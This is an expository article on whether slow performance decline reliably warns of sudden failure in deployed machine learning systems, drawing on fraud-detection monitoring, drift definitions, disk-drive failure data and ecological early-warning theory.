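# Does Gradual Degradation Reliably Precede Abrupt Failure in Deployed Machine Learning Systems?

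## How deployed models are watched after release

Model monitoring means measuring a machine learning model after its release to find out whether it still works as intended. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use as monitoring. They add that the field's methods and terms are still young. Many operators watch for a slow decline in performance and expect to notice it before an abrupt failure. They can count on this only if gradual degradation reliably comes first.

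Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *SHERLOCK* how the Chinese online retailer JD.com monitors a language model that analyses suspicious shopping accounts. Human experts accept or reject each analysis, and the main measure of the system's health is the share they accept, averaged over the past seven days. A downward trend that reaches a 5% drop triggers retraining. Over 90 days of observation, performance declined twice because fraudsters changed their tactics, and it recovered both times.

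The rule suits problems that build up over days. Suppose instead that acceptance fell overnight from 82%, the figure in JD.com's live tests, to 60%. With an even daily caseload, the seven-day average would fall by only about three points on the first day, and the alarm would not go off until the second.

### What changes once a model is in use

A model is a mathematical function whose parameters, often millions of numbers, are set by training on past data. After release, those parameters usually stay fixed until someone retrains the model, while almost everything around it keeps changing. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the model from the machine learning system in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. The model is often a small part of the system, which also includes the programs that gather and convert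 the data, the computers that run the model, the application that uses its output and the people in charge.

In Stripe's *How we built it*, the engineer Ryan Drapeau describes Radar, the payment company's fraud model, which evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and returns a decision in under 100 milliseconds. Models of this kind receive each characteristic through a data pipeline, a series of programs that collect, join and reformat records. Another team may own the first program and change it without knowing who depends on it.

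Downstream of the model, more rules turn its score into an action. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. One practitioner estimated that their team had about a hundred times as many decision rules as models.

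The model's decisions also change the data collected afterward. If a fraud model blocks a payment, nobody learns for certain whether it was fraud, and fraudsters try other methods when one stops working.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. For the fraud model, X is everything it receives about a payment, and Y is whether the payment is actually fraudulent. During training, the model learns to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of fraud given the details of the payment.

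Drift in the inputs, or covariate shift, means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) describes cardholders whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' behavior stays the same. The model receives more toy purchases in December, but a given toy purchase is no more suspicious than it was in June. The shift can still harm the model's performance if it learned little about toy shops in training.

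Drift in outcome frequencies, or prior probability shift, occurs when fraud as a whole becomes more or less common. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the standard definition, in which P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. Frauds look the same as before, but the probability that a given payment is fraudulent still changes. If a payment pattern is 100 times as common among frauds as among genuine purchases, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with that pattern is fraudulent about 9% of the time. If the fraud rate triples to three in 1,000, that probability rises to about 23%, although no fraudster has changed method. The mix of incoming payments has changed by only two in 1,000, which is easy to miss in statistics on the inputs.

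Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. For example, if fraudsters switch from buying expensive electronics to placing small grocery orders, a small grocery order becomes riskier than the training data suggested. In the purest case, the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same, so the change can be detected only from the true outcomes.

Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, note that published definitions of drift often conflict, and they reduce them all to two types. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, classify drift by cause, calling it natural when customers or markets change and unnatural when a pipeline error corrupts the data. A sudden fall in the average payment could be natural drift caused by a sales campaign, or unnatural drift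 caused by a program that has started to record cents as whole units.

### What operators measure

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is nearly useless for judging a fraud model. According to Stripe, roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate. Fraud teams instead track the share of frauds that the model catches and the share of its fraud flags that are correct. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

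Ranking quality is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten payments with a predicted risk of 10% will be fraudulent.

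One of these measures can change while another stays the same. In the example of tripled fraud, AUROC does not change, because fraudulent and genuine payments each look as they did before and the model ranks them as well as it did. Calibration does get worse, since payments with a predicted risk of 9% now turn out to be fraud 23% of the time, and an operator who plots only AUROC would not see this.

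| Measure | What it covers in a fraud model | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, frauds caught, correct flags, F1 | How often decisions are right | Yes |
| AUROC | Whether frauds rank above genuine payments | Yes |
| Calibration | Whether a stated 10% risk means 10% | Yes |
| Input statistics | Missing fields, impossible values, shifts in amounts or countries | No |
| Prediction statistics | The share of payments flagged, the spread of risk scores | No |
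| Latency and error rates | Slow answers, failed requests | No |
| User complaints | Customers with wrongly blocked cards | No, though a complaint is a rough label in itself |

A label is the true outcome against which a prediction is scored. In card fraud, human investigators determine the label by consulting the cardholder, and Lucas and Jurgovsky put the average wait at a week. Shankar and Parameswaran conclude that practitioners of many systems cannot track even accuracy in real time. Blocking a payment also prevents the outcome needed to score the prediction. One team in the focus groups addressed this by setting aside a slice of traffic for which the model makes predictions but nobody acts on them. Other teams could not afford to do this, or their regulators would not allow it.

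Without labels, operators use proxy signals, which stand in for accuracy. Six of the seven focus groups tracked statistics on predictions, and five tracked statistics on the inputs at prediction time, such as the share of missing values. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review, lists methods that use the model's own uncertainty or a second model trained for the purpose.

Shankar and Parameswaran sketch a simpler way to estimate accuracy, using a model that predicts which New York taxi riders will tip well. If accuracy in training was 80% for rides in one neighbourhood and 50% in another, and the deployed model receives 100 rides from the first and 500 from the second, its expected accuracy is 55%. This estimate is sound if only the mix of rides has changed. If riders in both neighbourhoods begin to tip differently, which is concept drift, the estimate stays at 55%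 even if the real accuracy changes.

Teams monitor latency and error rates as they would for other software, and such metrics sometimes expose a fault in the data. One practitioner investigated a sharp drop in the number of predictions and found that an input from an upstream system was empty. Teams also rely a good deal on complaints to find problems, and another practitioner told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool."

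A monitor, in the narrow sense, is a program that computes one of these measures on a schedule or continuously, compares it with a baseline such as last month's values, and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. People choose the baseline and the threshold. After an alert, people usually decide whether to retrain the model on newer data, roll back to an earlier version, repair the pipeline or do nothing. Many teams also limit damage with a staged rollout, in which a change reaches a small share of traffic before everyone receives it. After a serious incident, the operator may write a postmortem, an account of what happened, when and why. Postmortems are one of the few ways outsiders can check what the monitors showed before a failure.

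The practices described above are those of better-equipped teams. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a global survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in production had no monitoring, and existing monitoring tended to cover the inputs. There is also little evidence that monitors work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 approaches and tools, of which only nine had been evaluated in live use.

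### Slow decay and sudden failure

Practitioners commonly believe that deployed models degrade slowly and that monitoring will show the decline, and standard professional advice reflects this. Amazon Web Services' *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation* tells customers that performance can degrade over time and that they should set alerts for drift and work out when to retrain. *Model Monitoring*, from the data company Snowflake, says that a failing model's predictions "just slowly stop matching reality". Both companies sell monitoring tools, so their pages are better evidence of what the industry believes than of how models fail.

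It is plausible that deployed models degrade gradually, because shopping habits, prices and populations mostly change in small steps, and averaging a measure over millions of payments smooths those steps further. Experience often fits this pattern. *LAVA* (2024) reports that a Google model that helps place virtual machines on servers stayed accurate for several months after release, and that retraining it about once a month was enough to keep its accuracy high. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed an unchanged fraud detector through four successive periods and found that F1 declined in every period, falling from 0.27 to 0.20 overall. The steepest decline coincided with a drop in the fraud rate from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers F1 somewhat even when a model ranks payments as well as before, so degradation in the model may not explain the whole decline. A study that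 Snowflake cites observed degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs it tested.

Gradual degradation is useful to an operator as a warning only if it comes before the abrupt failure in the same model. A monitor also has to distinguish it from harmless drift early enough to leave time for a repair, and somebody has to act on the alarm.

Other engineers doubt the first step. Shankar and Parameswaran argue that traditional software typically breaks only when its infrastructure does, but that machine learning pipelines "can also fail unpredictably due to data issues". For example, the fraud model receives the country of each card on Monday, but another team renames the field overnight, and on Tuesday the model receives blanks. It still returns scores, many of them wrong. Monday's charts showed no sign of the problem because it had not started yet.

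Practitioners in the focus groups described many similar cases. Corrupt, stale or missing data were the dominant type of failure, coming up in six of the seven sessions. One practitioner described a configuration change after which "immediately you see the change, this sharp distributional change". In another case, an upstream service outage caused false alarms for some groups of customers and missed cases for others. People can also cause sudden changes. Stripe has seen a growing share of high-velocity card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers in rapid succession, and such an attack can begin without any build-up in the victim's own data.

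Engineers on both sides of the debate say that models fail silently, meaning that a model makes wrong decisions without a crash or an error message. The term covers both gradual and abrupt failures. One team discovered after a few months that a filter in its pipeline had been discarding a quarter of its data. Because nobody was checking, the filter may well have been discarding that much since its first day.

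How operators average a metric also affects whether a failure looks gradual or sudden. A seven-day average like JD.com's spreads an overnight collapse over a week, and someone could later mistake it for gradual decline. Averages can also hide a real decline. In their survey of the literature, Leest and colleagues point out that failures often stay within a small part of the inputs and don't show up in overall figures. For example, a fraud model might get worse on one country's cards for months while its overall performance hardly changes. If that country's traffic then surged, the failure would look sudden.

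## What counts as gradual decline, abrupt failure and usable warning

Engineering glossaries often define sudden failure in a way that rules out prior warning. *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, a glossary from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, defines a sudden failure as one that prior examination could not anticipate. The glossary of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* uses the term only for failures with no prior degradation. Under either definition, a sudden failure could never follow a visible decline, so no data could test whether operators are right to expect one. A testable definition has to describe how performance falls without specifying what came before the fall.

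### The shape of a fall

Let M(t) be the value of a metric at time t, where higher is better, and let L be the lowest acceptable value. For the fraud model, M could be the share of frauds caught, measured daily, and L could be 70%.

Gradual degradation is a decline in M spread over many measurement intervals, with each step small compared with the total fall. An abrupt failure is a fall past L within one or a few intervals that is also large compared with the usual change between measurements. The definition requires a large fall because even a very slow decline crosses L between one measurement and the next.

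| Share of frauds caught (limit 70%) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Falls from 80% by 0.1 points a day for 120 days, to 68% | Gradual degradation past the limit, no abrupt failure |
| Falls from 80% by 0.1 points a day for 40 days, then stays at 76% | Gradual degradation, no failure |
| Stays at 80%, then falls to 50% overnight | Abrupt failure with no decline before it |
| Falls from 80% by 0.1 points a day for 40 days, then to 50% overnight | Abrupt failure after gradual degradation |

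Operators who rely on a warning expect abrupt failures to usually follow a gradual decline, as in the last history, and overnight falls from a steady 80% to be rare. A team that has caught a dozen gradual declines in time has learned little about whether this is true, because none of those declines ended in an abrupt failure.

The measurement interval matters as much as the limit. A fall that takes three weeks looks gradual on a daily chart but like a single step on a monthly one. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) faced the same problem in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, which formally defines drift in data. They call a drift abrupt if the change from one stable distribution to the next takes no longer than a time δ, and gradual if the distribution never changes by more than an amount μ within a period ν. They leave all three values to the user, since a sensible choice for a stock market would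 be wrong for a hospital. These definitions describe the data, not the model's performance, so an abrupt drift may leave M unchanged.

### The time budget

A warning is usable only if the lead time, from the alarm to the failure, is at least as long as the response time, which the operator needs to diagnose the problem and roll back, retrain or switch off. Suppose that a decline starts at time S and the failure comes at time F. The monitor has to wait for labels, and then for enough of them to tell a real decline from noise, so the alarm goes off at S + label delay + detection delay. The warning is therefore usable only if

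F − S ≥ label delay + detection delay + response time.

Lucas and Jurgovsky give an average label delay of seven days for card fraud. If detection takes another five days and a response takes three, the decline must begin at least 15 days before the failure to give usable warning. If it begins ten days before, the alarm goes off two days after the failure. Provided that it changes as soon as the decline begins, a proxy signal that needs no labels would cut the requirement to eight days and give five days' notice of the failure in the ten-day case.

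Response time depends on the cause. Rolling back to last week's version may take minutes and fix a faulty release. It doesn't help when fraudsters have changed their methods, because last week's version is no better at detecting the new ones. Retraining would help, but it needs labelled examples of the new frauds.

Maintenance engineers have a similar measure of warning time for machinery, called the P-F interval. It runs from when an inspection could first reveal a developing fault to when the machine stops doing its job. In an article for Reliabilityweb, Gary West, who has spent decades maintaining reactor plants, lists the usual conditions for relying on inspections. The early sign must be clear, the interval must be reasonably consistent, the time between inspections must be shorter than the interval, and enough time must remain after detection to do something useful.

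West also shows how to calculate the number of inspections needed. If each one finds an existing fault with probability θ, the chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − θ)^n. In West's example, a structure might collapse two years after the first of its hidden bolts starts to loosen, and an inspector notices a loose bolt 90% of the time. To reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100,000, the owner needs five inspections in those two years, where the common rule of thumb would give two. The formula assumes that inspections are independent, but a monitor often misses the same faults every time. For example, a chart that does not separate countries will miss a decline in one small country however many times it is checked.

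Sometimes a failure follows a fault so quickly that there is little time for a warning. Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, introduced faults into a hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, and timed how long users took to notice a failure. Hardware faults caused failures after 0.6 seconds on average and software faults after 54 seconds. These times start at the fault itself, so even a perfect monitor could give no more warning than this. An automatic safeguard might act within 54 seconds, but an engineer could not. Cerveira and colleagues recommend measuring these times before building any failure predictor, because the results may show that prediction is not viable.

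### Coverage and precision

The claim that declines come before failures can refer to coverage, the share of abrupt failures preceded by a detectable decline, or to precision, the share of detectable declines followed by an abrupt failure. The invented figures below describe 1,000 model-months, where a model-month is one model in use for one month.

| | Abrupt failure | No abrupt failure | Total |
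|---|---|---|---|
| Decline detected first | 12 | 200 | 212 |
| No decline detected | 8 | 780 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is 12 out of 212, or 5.7%. Declines are still informative, because the risk of abrupt failure is 5.7% in months with a decline and 1% in months without one. If declines and failures were unrelated, about four of the 20 failures would still have followed a decline by chance.

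The claim that gradual degradation reliably precedes abrupt failure is about coverage, the share of abrupt failures that follow a gradual decline. No standard sets how high coverage must be, but anyone who treats a flat chart as a sign of safety needs it to be close to 100%. At 60% coverage, two in five abrupt failures happen while the chart is flat.

The precision an operator needs depends on how much worse a failure is than a response. Here, responding to every decline means 212 responses to prevent at most 12 failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 18 times as bad as a response. That is easily true if responding means spending ten minutes with a chart, but it may not be if it means taking the fraud model out of service.

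Coverage is also easy to inflate. Almost any model declines at some point in a year, so an investigator who looks back a year from each failure will nearly always find a decline. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the length of the period in advance and checking how often declines occur in equally long periods without a failure.

Published scores for drift detectors measure how well alarms match drifts, not whether they give usable warning of failure. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial drift inserted. An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the drift starts and before a deadline some time after the drift ends. When the drift is abrupt, every correct alarm therefore comes after the change. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct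 by this definition, whether or not the model fails. Likewise, Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts for online services, defines recall as the share of significant events that trigger an alert. An alert in the middle of an outage counts, so a monitor could score perfectly on either measure without ever warning an operator in advance.

### How the choice of metric makes a fall abrupt

The same change can be slow in one metric and fast in another. An AI agent, here a language model that carries out a task as a series of steps, might need to get 100 steps in a row right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^100. When p falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the task's success rate falls from about 90% to about 37%.

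If p then falls by 0.001 a week for nine weeks, reliability per step drops from 99.9% to 99.0%, a change barely visible on most charts. Task success falls to 82% after one week, 74% after two and 67% after three. If the limit is 70%, the agent fails in the third week, while 99.6% of its steps still succeed. A weekly chart of task success shows a steep decline, but a chart with one point every four weeks shows an abrupt failure, with success dropping from 90% to 61% in a single interval.

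*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given step accuracy. When p falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the length at which half of all attempts succeed falls from 693 steps to 69. Real agents depart from these assumptions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, the model Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. Compounding alone predicts that it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. A few stronger models still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. The p^100 calculation is therefore a baseline, and a given agent may do better or worse.

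Thresholds have a sharper effect, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in general form: a score z changes smoothly, but the reported result is 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the result jumps when z crosses τ. Suppose the fraud model blocks any payment with a risk score above 0.80, and one type of fraud gets scores spread evenly between 0.91 and 0.93. The scores then fall by 0.01 a week as fraudsters refine their method. For 11 weeks the model blocks all of these frauds. After 12 weeks it blocks half of them, and after 13 it blocks none. An operator who plots only blocked frauds sees a sudden collapse, whereas plotting the average score for the same frauds would give nearly three months' notice.

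Some sudden failures may have no gradual decline behind them, even one that a better metric could reveal. Researchers have debated a similar question about improvement, because some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics and disappear when researchers use smooth ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and with a continuous error score, and still found a tipping point in performance. Both works are about models in training, not models in decline, but they give no reason to assume that a smoother metric will always make an abrupt change look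 gradual.

Overall averages have the opposite effect: they can hide the damage from what Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift, a change confined to part of the inputs. Suppose cards from one country account for 2% of all frauds, and the share of those frauds that the model catches drops overnight from 80% to 20%. The overall catch rate slips from 80% to 78.8%, so an abrupt failure for that country looks like a small dip for the whole model. If the country's share of frauds later jumps to 30%, the overall rate falls to 62%. The first drop gives usable warning of the second only if someone is measuring that country separately.

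### Steps that look like slopes, and slopes made of steps

Smoothing can make an abrupt failure look as if a warning preceded it. In the JD.com example, the seven-day average turns the overnight fall from 82% to 60% into seven equal steps. The average drops below a 70% limit on the fourth day, so someone who reads the chart a month later might report three days of decline before the failure, although the system had already failed on the first day.

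The remedy is to date the failure from the unsmoothed figures where possible. Some averaging is unavoidable because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out, we can observe only samples from the underlying distribution. With only 50 cases a day, for example, an acceptance rate of 82% would vary by about five points from day to day by chance alone. Any lead time shorter than the averaging window is suspect.

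Conversely, a gradual decline can consist of many small, separate drops. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. One rule allows an update to be slightly worse than the currently approved version on one measure, within a set margin, if it is better on another. Under simple rules such as this one, accuracy regularly deteriorated from update to update, even though the simulated patients never changed. Drug researchers call this effect bio-creep.

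If ten monthly updates each lower performance by one point, the ten-point loss is gradual degradation, even though each drop was sudden. If the same ten updates go out within a week and performance is charted weekly, the loss is a single step, and it counts as an abrupt failure if it crosses the limit. Webb and colleagues concede that a run of small abrupt drifts is hard to distinguish from one extended drift. A monitor that uses last month's values as its baseline has the same weakness as the approval rule, since no month looks much worse than the one before.

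### Warning signals in Google's disk drives

Engineers have counted both missed failures and false alarms for hard disks. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007), Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso studied more than 100,000 drives in Google's data centers over nine months. The drives produced a standard set of health signals known as SMART, and the study counted a drive as failed if technicians replaced it during a repair. The technicians did not use the signals in their diagnoses, so the signals could not have influenced which drives counted as failures.

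Four signals were strongly linked to drive failure. One was the scan error, which a drive records when it finds a defect while checking its own surface. In the 60 days after its first scan error, a drive was 39 times as likely to fail as a drive without one. But over 56% of the drives that failed had shown none of the four signals, so no predictor based on those signals alone could have caught more than 44% of the failures.

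Even after all the other signals except temperature were added, over 36% of failed drives had shown no sign of trouble. This figure overstates how useful the signals were as warnings, because one of those added was seek errors, which more than 72% of all drives had recorded. An alarm triggered by any signal would therefore have gone off for most of the healthy drives too.

Even the best signal had limited precision. A little over 70% of drives were still working eight months after their first scan error. Replacing every drive at its first scan error would have meant discarding about seven drives that would have lasted those eight months for every three that would have failed. Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that the signals could help forecast failures across a fleet but were unlikely to predict the failure of individual drives.

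These percentages don't apply directly to machine learning, because disks wear out physically, unlike a model's parameters. But they do show that a signal can be associated with 39-fold higher odds of failure and still be absent before most failures.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on slow decline as a warning has four premises:

1. A gradual decline comes before nearly every abrupt failure.
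2. A monitor can detect that decline and tell it from harmless drift.
3. The alarm comes early enough, so that lead time is at least response time.
4. The operator acts on the alarm, and the action works.

If all four hold, an operator who watches for slow decline can prevent or limit most abrupt failures. Disaster agencies reason similarly about floods and storms. *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists knowledge of the risk, detection, communication and preparedness as linked parts, and states that a failure in one could cause the whole system to fail.

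Losses compound across stages. In the invented table, a detectable decline came before 12 of the 20 failures. If the alarm came in time for eight of those 12, and operators acted successfully on six of the eight, they averted six of the 20 failures, or 30%, even though no single stage lost more than 40% of the cases that reached it.

The premises are also hard to satisfy together. A monitor that waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Reacting to every dip gives more notice, but the people on call may stop checking the alerts after a few dozen false alarms. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* states that no alert can have perfect precision, perfect recall and instant detection at once.

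Engineering can make up for some of these losses. Better statistics make a monitor more accurate, faster labels allow earlier alarms, and automatic rollback doesn't have to wait for a person to respond. None of this helps if the metric and every other measurement stayed flat until the failure.

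## When theory predicts a warning before sudden change

Fluctuations in a metric can warn of a failure even while its average stays level. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied this closely, because lakes, fisheries and coral reefs sometimes change abruptly after years of apparent stability. They call the point at which a system loses its old state a tipping point. They expect a warning mainly because of critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point.

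### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare such a system to a particle at the bottom of a well. Small disturbances push the particle up the side, and the slope brings it back. If outside conditions slowly make the well shallower, the pull back weakens and each return takes longer. Eventually the well disappears and the particle moves to another, possibly distant, state. In ecology, the usual version is the fold bifurcation. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe it as a collision between a stable state and an unstable one that destroys both.

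Let x be the system's distance from its resting state. Near that state, a simple linear model describes how x changes:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The first term is the restoring force, which pulls x back towards zero at rate λ. The second adds random disturbances of size σ, where dW is a small step of a random walk. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives an equation of this form by keeping only the linear part of a system's dynamics, an approximation that works for small deviations.

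Without further noise, a disturbance shrinks as e^(−λt), so 1/λ measures the recovery time. With noise, x settles into fluctuations with variance σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between two values of x measured a time Δt apart, is e^(−λΔt). The variance and autocorrelation both rise as λ falls.

Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day and someone measures x once a day (Δt = 1). The recovery time lengthens from one day to ten, the variance rises from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The average of x stays at zero throughout, so a chart of averages would not show the change.

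Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured the effect directly in a laser, which has a tipping point at the power where it starts to emit light. They held the power fixed at various levels, disturbed the laser with one-microsecond pulses and timed its response. On average, the response lasted longest at the threshold. At powers below that, these pulses gave no useful sign that the threshold was near, but 2.5-microsecond pulses did.

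### What the prediction assumes

Theory predicts a warning only when outside conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery and the change weakens the restoring force. When Marconi and colleagues raised the laser's power steadily instead of holding it fixed, the slowest response came after the laser had passed its threshold, too late to be a useful warning. Their formula puts the slowest response 1.6% past the threshold for a slow ramp and 6.4% past it for one four times as fast, and the measurements partly agreed.

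The noise also has to be small, because the linear model describes only the bottom of the well. A large enough disturbance can push the system out while λ is still high.

Finally, measurements have to be frequent. If λ again falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the autocorrelation of weekly measurements rises from almost zero to 0.50, but that of monthly measurements reaches only 0.05. Analysts usually compute the variance and autocorrelation within a window that slides along the data, then test whether they trend upward. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. With weekly measurements, a single window would take seven months to a year to fill.

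Smoothing a metric also makes a rise in autocorrelation harder to detect. Two successive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, so their autocorrelation is about 0.86 even if the daily figures are pure noise. If an operator stores only an average like JD.com's, the autocorrelation is already close to its maximum of 1 and has little room to rise.

### Sudden changes that give no such signal

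Outside shocks are the simplest exception. A single heatwave can bleach a healthy coral reef, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no warning in such cases because the shock does not depend on how close the reef is to a tipping point.

Random noise can also push a system out of a well that has not changed. In the formula that Ritchie and Sieber use, the average wait for such an escape is proportional to e^(ΔU/D), where ΔU is the depth of the well and D = σ²/2 is the strength of the noise. Recovery is as fast shortly before the escape as it was a year earlier, because λ has not changed. Stronger noise raises the variance, but it shortens the average wait by a much larger factor. If ΔU/D is 12 and the noise strength grows by half, the variance also grows by half, while the average wait becomes about 55 times shorter.

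Sources give different but compatible accounts of transitions that depend on the speed of change. Here the well keeps its shape but moves, and if it moves too fast, the particle falls behind and slips over the edge. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that critical slowing down doesn't occur, because the resting state is as stable as before at every moment. Ritchie and Sieber simulated the particle itself and found that autocorrelation and variance do rise, but late. Autocorrelation had only just started to rise when the well was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. The particle was most likely to escape about three recovery times after the well reached its top speed. Both accounts can hold because the bottom of the well never weakens, but a particle that lags behind sits higher on the side, where the pull is weaker. The difference matters little to an operator, who would get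 at most about three days' notice from a system that normally recovers in a day.

Even a textbook fold bifurcation can give no warning in the variable someone is monitoring. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats the adults of a prey species but not the young. They slowly raised the predator's death rate until its population collapsed. Fluctuations in the numbers of predators and adult prey gave no warning. Fluctuations in the number of young prey did, but only when random disturbances affected the young directly and independently of the other groups. When the same disturbances affected all three groups together, as bad weather might, no group showed a warning.

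Recovery still slows in this model, as the mathematics predicts, but only along one direction, a particular combination of the three populations that consists almost entirely of young prey. Boerlijst and colleagues expect weaker signals in more complex systems, where the slow direction is one among many. They also point out that fisheries often count only older fish.

Variance and autocorrelation sometimes fall before a sudden change instead of rising. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, studied systems whose potential well becomes narrower without becoming shallower. The sides get steeper, so the system recovers faster and fluctuates less, but the edge is also closer. Halving the well's width cuts the variance to a quarter and makes the system escape four times as soon. In their simulations of a species losing territory,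 variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half, which someone watching for rising variance would have taken as a sign that the species was becoming safer, yet all 5,000 populations died out.

False alarms are common too. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no tipping point. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that noise that is correlated over time and changes in character can look like critical slowing down. According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, variability in financial markets rose before every known crash in the data, but it also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed.

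### The prosecutor's fallacy

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers who test warning signals only on systems that collapsed make a mistake similar to the one behind a conviction that the California Supreme Court overturned in 1968. The conviction rested on a mathematics instructor's calculation that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the witness's description. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so a small chance of matching does not mean a small chance of innocence.

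To show this, they simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept every parameter constant, so the population never moved closer to a tipping point, but 266 of the simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation trended upward more often than in the simulations as a whole.

The reason is that a system can escape a strong pull by chance only if it moves quickly in a run of steps in the same direction. Those steps resemble each other and lie far from the average, so they raise both indicators in the last window before the collapse. A population in the middle of such a run was still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the rise should not count as a successful forecast. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) found the same upward trends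 before any unusually large deviation, even in the linear model above, which has only one resting state and so cannot tip into another.

Collections of postmortems have the same weakness, since engineers rarely write one when nothing has failed. Comparing the weeks before failures with weeks without failures would help, but a failure that has already begun may make the readings erratic. A safer test is to log each alarm when it goes off and later count how many were followed by a failure.

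### How the indicators perform on real data

*Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 abrupt transitions in historical records: seven losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of two ice ages and three upheavals in Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time and seven or more about 39%. On these figures alone, the evidence that rising variance warns of a transition is suggestive, and the evidence that rising autocorrelation does is negligible.

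In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten Italian honeybee hives. Parasitic mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. The theory applies here in principle, because standard models of a bee colony show critical slowing down before a tipping point.

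Variance and autocorrelation often rose both in hives that later collapsed and in hives that survived. AUROC, here the probability that a collapsing hive gives a stronger signal than a surviving one, was 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation. Average temperature had the highest AUROC, at 0.66. But with only five hives in each group, chance typically moves AUROC about 0.2 away from 0.5, so none of these results clearly differs from guessing. In simulations, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting significant signal in a year of data at any sampling rate, and even under ideal conditions a signal took about 1,600 days to emerge.

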